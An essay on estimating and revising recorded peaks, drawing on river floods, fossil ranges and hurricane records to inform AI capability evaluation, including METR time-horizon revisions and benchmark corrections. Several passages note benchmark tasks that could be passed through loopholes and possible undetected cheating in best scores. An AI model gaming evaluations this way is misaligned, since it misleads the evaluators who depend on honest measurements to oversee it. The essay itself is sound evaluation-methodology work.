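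AI researchers have no equation like this for capability, which can peak several times during a training run or not at all. A developer that trains many small models with the same recipe could fit a typical curve to all of them, as drug researchers do with patients. But the developer would have little reason to expect the same curve from a new recipe or a much larger model.

The FDA's rule about the first sample needs no equation, so AI testers could adopt it directly. They would flag any series of tests in which the first or last score is the highest, because the peak may lie outside the tested period. Most reports on frontier models would carry this flag, since the latest score is usually the highest. Testers could also schedule extra tests when they expect capability to change quickly, such as at the start of a new training phase.

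### River floods

Hydrologists use a crest-stage gage to record a stream's highest water level between visits. The US Geological Survey manual *The operation and maintenance of a crest-stage gaging station* describes a vented pipe that fills as the stream rises. Ground cork inside the pipe floats up with the water and sticks to a metal staff when the water falls. On the next visit, a technician pulls out the staff and measures the height of the cork line.

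A crest-stage gauge marks the peak water level, so nobody has to assume how the water rose and fell. It catches a peak that lasts only a few minutes at night, but it doesn't record when the peak occurred. USGS has 27 of these gauges on small streams in Vermont. One in East Barnet marked a crest of 18.66 feet, only 0.03 feet above the highest level in its 35-year record.

Floods leave high-water marks, such as lines of mud and debris, which USGS uses to verify the peak at most of its gauges, according to its *Engineered High-Water Mark Indicators*. These marks matter most when a gauge fails. During the Texas floods of May 2015, one gauge stopped working when the river reached 40 feet. Surveyors later found marks at 44.90 feet, according to USGS, so the highest recorded reading was almost 5 feet below the peak.

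A worse flood struck Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025. In its monthly summary, the National Weather Service (2025) lists a crest of 37.52 feet for the Guadalupe River at Hunt and notes that the flood destroyed the gauge. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the river was still rising at a nearly constant rate when the gauge failed. So 37.52 feet is the highest level observed, and the true crest was probably higher.

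#### From a mark to a flow

Engineers who design bridges and dams also need to know how much water passed each second, and a mark shows only how high it came. USGS's *General field and office procedures for indirect discharge measurements* describes how surveyors return after a flood, measure the marks and the shape of the channel, and calculate the peak flow from hydraulic equations. The slope-area method, for example, uses the Manning formula, which the Bureau of Reclamation's *Special Measurement Methods in Open Channels* gives as

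Q = (1.486 ÷ n) × A × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2).

Q is the flow in cubic feet per second, A is the cross-sectional area of the water in square feet, and S is the slope of the flow. R is the hydraulic radius, which is A divided by the length of channel bed and bank that the water touches in the cross-section. The roughness n describes how much the bed and banks slow the water down.

Suppose the marks show that the water filled 5,000 square feet of channel, with a hydraulic radius of 10 feet and a slope of 0.0025. The peak flow was about 49,000 cubic feet per second if the channel's roughness was 0.035, but only about 38,000 if it was 0.045. Engineers have to estimate roughness because they can't measure it directly, as *Linear error analysis of slope-area discharge determinations* (1987) points out. The flood may also have dug out or filled in the channel, leaving engineers to survey a different shape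 from the one it had at the peak.

These errors can be large in the most extreme floods. *An Evaluation of Selected Extraordinary Floods in the United States* (Costa and Jarrett, 2008) re-examined the 30 peak flows that define the upper limit of recorded US floods. Engineers had calculated 21 of them by the slope-area method alone. Costa and Jarrett rated none of the indirect measurements better than "fair". They concluded that two of the floods had probably been debris flows, moving mixtures of rock, mud and water, for which the slope-area method is unsuitable.

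The estimate for the flood at Hunt is 314,000 cubic feet per second, compared with 206,000 for the previous record in 1932. Bose and colleagues think the new figure is probably a lower bound, because the gauge failed while the river was still rising. That argument applies to the gauge's last reading, but not so clearly to this estimate, which engineers calculated from high-water marks. If the engineers misjudged the roughness of the channel, the estimate could just as well be too high.

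#### A crest gauge for AI

An AI company could similarly log the hardest tasks that its model completes in ordinary use. Software would need to be able to check the results, as when a proof checker accepts a mathematical proof or an attack works in a closed test network. For each new record, the company would save the transcript, the model version, the tools and the number of tokens. The log would cover the time between scheduled tests and include setups that no tester had thought of. Unlike the cork, it would also show when each record occurred.

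The pipe in a river gauge takes in water whenever the river rises, but a log of an AI model's best results can contain only tasks that somebody tried. Few customers ask a model to break into a hardened network, so the lack of a logged success would be weak evidence that the model can't do it. The log would also miss anything an attacker did with a stolen or downloaded copy. It can therefore raise the observed maximum but can't set an upper limit on the model's capability.

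The entries also need a common scale. The staff in a crest-stage gauge rests on a fixed pin, so technicians can compare heights from different years. A company could rank tasks by how long they take skilled people, as METR does, but it would have to estimate that time for tasks that arrive without warning.

The user's contribution has the same role as the roughness of the channel. If an expert and a model find a serious software flaw together, the log doesn't show how much the model could have done alone. The company can investigate this by giving the same model version the task several more times without the expert. These runs would also show whether the record was a lucky result among millions of conversations.

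### Fossils

Palaeontologists estimate when a species went extinct from the few individuals that became fossils. The last of these almost always died some time before the extinction. This is called the Signor–Lipps effect, after Philip Signor and Jere Lipps, who described it in 1982. It can make a sudden mass extinction look gradual, because the last known fossils of different species lie at different levels in the rock.

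To allow for the missing time, Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical confidence intervals and Bayesian probability estimates*, calculated how far to extend the range between the first and last finds. For n finds and a confidence level p, the extension at one end, as a fraction of the observed range, is

(1 − p)^(−1 ÷ (n − 1)) − 1.

With 10 fossil finds, the 95% confidence limit on a species' survival is above the last find by 0.394 times the span of the finds. If the finds span 50 metres of rock, the species may have survived for up to another 20 metres above the last one.

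The formula assumes that the nine finds above the lowest one are each equally likely to be anywhere between it and the true end. The extension is too short only if all nine fall within the lowest 1 ÷ 1.394, or 72%, of that distance. The chance of this is 0.72 to the ninth power, or about 5%.

| Number of finds | 95% extension at one end, as a share of the observed range |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,900% |
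| 3 | 347% |
| 5 | 112% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 50 | 6% |

Strauss and Sadler extend the range by the average gap between finds to get a single best estimate instead of a limit. With 10 finds over 50 metres, the average gap is about 5.6 metres.

The main example was a set of ammonites, extinct shelled relatives of squid, from Seymour Island in Antarctica. The rock there is much the same throughout, and frozen ground limited collectors to surface fossils, so it was reasonable to assume that the finds were random. Later fieldwork near the top of the ammonites' range found specimens above the previously observed limits. This confirmed that the observed ranges had been too short, but not that the 95% limits were right 95% of the time.

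#### Why finds are seldom random

According to *Confidence intervals on stratigraphic ranges*, the formula assumes that fossils occur at random levels and that collectors have searched every level equally hard. In *Confidence Intervals on Stratigraphic Ranges When Recovery Potential Is Unknown*, Wang, Everson and colleagues (2008) say it is unrealistic to assume an equal chance of finding a fossil at every level. Some kinds of rock preserve shells better than others, and collectors tend to return to places where they have already found fossils.

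The most serious problem arises when a species becomes rare before it dies out. Solow warned in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed* (2003) that the true end can then lie outside the calculated limit far more often than the confidence level implies. For example, if the density of finds falls in a straight line to zero at the extinction, a "95%" limit based on 10 finds would include the true end only about 53% of the time.

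AI testers could use the formula in reverse to estimate when a model gained an ability, since the first recorded success usually comes some time after that. If a usage log shows 10 successes at random moments over 90 days, the 95% limit is about 35 days before the first one. The moments must be random, though. Users might attempt the task more often after someone publishes a guide, so the first success would mostly show when people became interested.

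Scheduled tests break the assumption in another way. In a PaleoNet mailing-list post, *When to apply confidence intervals*, the palaeontologist who later extended the method warns against using it on evenly spaced samples that all contain the fossil. As a crude check, he compares the average gap between finds with the standard deviation of the gaps. The two should be about equal, but the standard deviation is zero when the finds are evenly spaced.

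Suppose a model passes four monthly tests in a row. The formula would put the limit about five months before the first pass. But if the model failed the same test one month before the first pass, it probably gained the ability during that month. The failed test gives a much tighter limit, provided the setup was good enough to reveal the ability. Palaeontologists have the same difficulty with a layer that contains no fossils, because the species may have lived there without leaving any.

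A developer might also want to extend the range of scores from different setups. Ten setups with scores from 40 to 65 would give a 95% upper limit of about 75. This calculation assumes that a setup is as likely to score near the model's peak as anywhere else in the range. But setups that bring out nearly everything a model can do are probably rare, just as fossils are when a species is dying out. If so, the limit of 75 would be too low much more often than 5% of the time.

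## When and how are published peaks revised?

A published peak can change long after the event without a new measurement, because analysts may find a mistake, weigh the old data differently or replace the scale. Meteorologists have had procedures for such changes for decades. AI evaluators revised several well-known figures in 2026, but their procedures are newer and less formal.

### Hurricane Melissa's extra 5 mph

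The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update* (Kelly, 2025) put the storm's maximum sustained wind at 185 mph (160 knots) when it came ashore in Jamaica on 28 October 2025. In its final report of February 2026, the Center raised its estimate of the storm's peak to 190 mph (165 knots), tying the Atlantic record set by Hurricane Allen in 1980. The new peak came about five and a half hours before landfall, and the landfall estimate stayed at 185 mph.

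The Center inferred Melissa's sustained wind of 190 mph from "a blend of satellite estimates, flight-level wind and dropsonde data", according to WeatherNation's *Anniversary* (2026). No instrument observed it directly. The Watchers reported that one dropsonde, an instrument dropped into a storm from an aircraft, recorded a gust of 252 mph in Melissa. That is the strongest gust any dropsonde has measured, but it was too brief to count as the official peak. ClickOrlando's *190 MPH* adds that satellite and aircraft data had already suggested 190 mph during the storm, so the revision probably came more from re-examining existing data than from new measurements.

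A blend like this depends heavily on judgement. When forecasters wrote the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 26* (2025), the day before the peak, they had two aircraft-based estimates of the surface wind: about 145 knots from the wind at flight level and 155 from a dropsonde. They settled on 150. The final track gives 155 knots for that evening, so the Center raised this value by 5 knots as well, half the difference between the two estimates.

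Before the final report came out, ljmac75 (2026), a member of a hobbyist forum, worked through the possible peaks in *NATL*. In this analysis, the strongest flight-level wind supports about 150 to 155 knots at the surface, and the strongest dropsonde supports 155 to 160. Blending them gives 155 knots, and adding a small allowance for wind the aircraft missed gives 160. The forum member also considers 165, which the Center eventually chose. Although this is an amateur's reading, it illustrates how one set of measurements can support several official peaks.

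Melissa's peak changed by 5 knots, the smallest step possible in a best track. The Center's specialists estimated an average error of 11 knots for major hurricanes, more than twice the size of the revision. If the peaks of Melissa and Allen have independent errors of that average size, the error in the difference between them averages about 16 knots. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the two storms were equally strong.

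The Center also revised Melissa's pressure at landfall upward, which made the storm look weaker because lower pressure usually means a stronger storm. Kelly had estimated 892 millibars, but The Weather Network's *305 km/h* gives the final value as 897. The real-time figure had tied the 1935 Labor Day hurricane for the lowest Atlantic landfall pressure. Weatherboy's *Hurricane Melissa Upgraded, Tying Strongest Hurricane Ever in Atlantic* (2026) now lists Melissa second, although the same review gave it a share of another record.

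### Reopening old hurricane seasons

The Center reviews every storm this way. *NHC Verification Report 2025 Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) describes a detailed report on each storm and a separate yearly report on forecast accuracy. Even a small revision can change a storm's category. A forum post, *2025 TCR's* (StormWeather, 2026), notes that the final report on Hurricane Priscilla set its peak at 100 knots, about 115 mph, which made it a major hurricane. That category starts at 111 mph, so an error of 5 knots could have put the storm below the threshold.

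Researchers also re-examine whole decades of older storms. In the Atlantic hurricane reanalysis, they collect ship logs, weather-station records and other historical reports, and use modern methods to estimate each storm's track and strength. The Center's Best Track Change Committee has to approve their proposed changes before they enter the official database.

The reanalysis of the 1931–43 seasons raised the estimated strength of some storms and lowered that of others. The Labor Day hurricane's peak rose from 160 to 185 mph, so the landfall record that Melissa tied is a revised value. Hurricane Camille of 1969 shared the overall record of 190 mph with Allen until a re-examination in 2014 lowered Camille's peak to 175 mph, so Melissa now shares that record only with Allen.

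A reanalysis can also add storms to the record or remove them. It did neither for 1885, but before satellites, a storm entered the record only if it struck a populated coast or met a ship. Researchers estimate that up to six storms a year went unrecorded between 1851 and 1885, so the strongest storm on record for one of those years may not have been the strongest that year.

### The annulled record at El Azizia

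An observer at El Azizia in Libya recorded 58 °C in September 1922, and the reading stood as the world record for 90 years. The World Meteorological Organization annulled it in 2012 after its investigators concluded that the inexperienced observer had probably misread the thermometer by about 7 °C. The reading also fitted poorly with those from nearby stations and with later ones from the same site.

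The WMO rejected the 58 °C reading from El Azizia rather than correcting it to 51 °C, so the record passed to 56.7 °C, measured in Death Valley, California, in 1913. The error may have been 7 degrees, but the world record fell by only 1.3 degrees because the next-highest reading was almost as high.

Record values deserve this scrutiny more than ordinary ones because, like the highest of several noisy test scores, they tend to be too high. A 7 °C error on a mild day would have gone unnoticed and done little harm.

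### METR's new task suite

In January 2026, METR revised the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, and changed the definition or human time estimate of another 53. Some old tasks had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, and others were easy to pass by exploiting a loophole. METR also moved to different testing software.

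The table shows how the 50% time horizons of several models changed, in minutes.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the table, rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, while the top of its 95% confidence interval fell from about 21 hours to about 12. When METR first announced the result, it warned that it would be surprised by a true horizon above 20 hours, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The old suite had too few long tasks to rule one out. For someone checking whether the model might exceed a danger threshold, the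 nine-hour drop in the upper limit matters more than the half-hour rise in the estimate.

The revision also made progress look faster, because it lowered the values for older models and raised them for newer ones. From the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 26-fold on the old suite and 61-fold on the new one. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

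METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. We can roughly separate the effects of the software and the tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR ran the old tasks on both the old and new software. The estimate fell 7%, from 289 minutes on the old software to 270 on the new. With the new tasks, it was 320 minutes, 19% higher. The net change was a rise of 11%, though random variation could account for some of both the fall and the rise.

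METR believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so version 1.1 estimates a slightly different quantity. The update also corrected the old estimate by repairing faulty tasks. An analyst could separate the two effects by recalculating the time horizons on the 102 tasks that METR carried over unchanged.

### A mistake in METR's curve fitting

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that affected both versions. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that it fits to each model's results:

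chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The software should have chosen the h and β that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also penalised large values of β, a common technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too flat.

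For a strong model, a curve that is too flat gives a 50% horizon that is too long. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. Its chance of success drops to 50% at about 10.1 hours if the slope β is 0.60, and at 12.4 hours if β is 0.55. Correcting the slope from 0.55 to 0.60 would therefore lower the 50% horizon by 19%, even though the model's success rate on one-hour tasks stays the same.

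The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut equals almost six weeks of progress. The mistake had mostly made 80% horizons too low instead.

METR found that some other assumptions had even larger effects. When it counted all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this change could only improve its record. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, and without them it became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours that would constrain the far end of the curve.

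Other choices also tended to lower the estimates for recent models:

- Different but reasonable curves reduced 50% horizons by up to 35%.
- Using only the tasks that METR has kept private cut Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from a few public research tasks on which the model had done very well.
- Allowing for errors in the human completion times reduced the same model's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though METR considers this adjustment very uncertain.

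METR did not adopt these alternatives as corrections. The regularisation was a mistake, but the others are choices on which competent analysts could disagree. Most of the results also stay within the wide confidence intervals METR had already published. Still, they indicate that a future version could lower Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by several hours without anyone discovering an error. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original study's main authors says that many people overstate the precision of these measurements.

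### Corrections to other AI benchmarks

The top launch score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, differs between versions of ARC Prize's paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 0.37% in the March 2026 version, while Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% in the April revision. The change is tiny on a scale that runs to 100%, but it moves the record from Google to Anthropic. The two percentages alone don't show whether the scoring, the runs or the list of models changed.

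Epoch AI made much larger corrections to FrontierMath. The June 2026 version addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The effect on old scores depends on the kind of error. If the stored answer was wrong, Epoch AI can regrade the models' original answers. If the problem itself was faulty, the corrected problem is a new task, and an old model has to attempt it before anyone knows whether it can solve it.

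Wrong stored answers lower the scores of strong models more than those of weak ones. Suppose a benchmark has 100 sound problems, but the stored answers to ten of them are wrong. A model that can solve all 100 problems scores 90. One that can solve half of them, including half of those ten, scores 45. Correcting the answers adds 10 points to the strong model's score and only 5 to the weak one's, so the measured progress between the two rises from 45 points to 50.

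A model's value on the Epoch Capabilities Index can change even if every existing benchmark score stays the same, because a new model's scores can change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark. OpenAI's o1 was at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. The 0.4-point difference is small compared with the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values are fixed because they define the scale. But someone who compares o1's value from one edition with another model's value from the next may mistake a change in the calculation for a difference in capability.

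### Five causes of revision

Some revisions change the estimate of what a system could do at the time. Others change how capability is measured, so the new number measures something different from the old one.

| Cause | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected scoring | Replacing a wrong stored answer | The estimate of the past peak |
| Changed statistical model | METR's March correction | The estimate of the past peak |
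| Changed tasks | METR's version 1.1 | Mainly the yardstick |
| Stronger elicitation of an old model | Running it with a better harness | The estimate, if the setup was available and within budget at the time |
| Discovery of a better system from the same period | METR's late addition of Claude Mythos Preview | The estimate of the frontier's past peak |

Suppose the invented model with a reported score of 67 was tested in March, and the testers later find that they wrongly marked three correct answers as failures. Its score becomes 70, and the 67 should stay in the record only as a superseded value. If another team then gets 74 from the same checkpoint with a harness that already existed in March and stayed within the budget, 74 becomes the best available estimate of the March peak.

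In September, a newly invented harness raises the score to 79. The weights are the same and the capability is real, but the score should be dated September because nobody could have used that harness in March. Later, the testers switch to harder tasks and the model scores 51. That score should go in a separate column, because a chart joining 74, 79 and 51 with a line would wrongly suggest that the model itself improved and then got much worse.

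Changes to the statistical model are harder to classify. METR's March correction replaced a wrong calculation with the intended one, so the new values are better estimates of the same quantity. If METR switched from its current curve to another reasonable one, neither set of values would be clearly right. Publishing both and treating the difference as part of the uncertainty would then be more informative.

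Discovering that a better system existed raises the frontier's past peak without changing any model's score. In May, METR added its March result for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, which raised the best known time horizon among systems that existed in March. The March peak among public systems did not change, because the model was not yet public. Hurricane historians similarly revise their records when they find an unlisted storm in a ship's log.

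These causes also move the published peak in different directions. Extra elicitation and newly discovered systems can only raise the observed maximum. It falls only when someone withdraws or lowers the result that set it, as happened at El Azizia, or changes how it is calculated. AI developers have more reason to look for capability that their competitors' harnesses missed than for lucky runs or undetected cheating in their own best results. Published AI peaks could therefore drift upwards unless evaluators check record scores as carefully as low ones.

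### What the records keep

A reader can follow a recent hurricane's revision from start to finish. The Center's website still carries the advisories from October 2025, with Melissa's original wind speed and pressure. The final report gives the new values and the evidence for them, and it is clear which body is responsible. Changes to older seasons go through the committee. Revisions can be slow (Camille's came 45 years after the storm), but readers know which value is official.

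METR's web page separates versions 1.0 and 1.1, lists updates by date, and links to the data and analysis code. Outsiders have used these to check METR's work. For example, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits a different statistical model to the public data. In a comment, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with how the post calculates 80% horizons.

METR kept the version number at 1.1 when it corrected the curve fitting in March, so values from before and after the correction carry the same label. Anyone who quotes a "version 1.1" time horizon therefore needs to give the date as well. The 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, come from the January edition. The answers to common questions on METR's page still give GPT-5 a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, almost exactly the version 1.0 figure, although version 1.1 raised it to 214 minutes,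 or 3 hours 34 minutes.

AI also has no counterpart to the WMO or the hurricane committee. Each evaluator corrects its own results, and no outside body decides which value stands when results conflict. A journalist, a regulator and the model's developer could each choose a different one of METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. A shared register would help even if no one had the power to settle disputes, as long as every entry gave the original and revised values, the date and cause of the change, and the name of whoever approved it.

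Evaluators also need to keep the evidence itself. METR made its March correction by recalculating from stored results, without rerunning any model. The new tasks required new runs, and METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models from version 1.0. It left out some because they were far from the frontier when released, and others because they needed major changes to the harness or were no longer publicly available. METR ran two older models, o1-preview and a version of GPT-4, on the new tasks before their developer retired them. If a model is retired before such runs, outside evaluators can correct the scoring of its stored answers but can't test it on other tasks.
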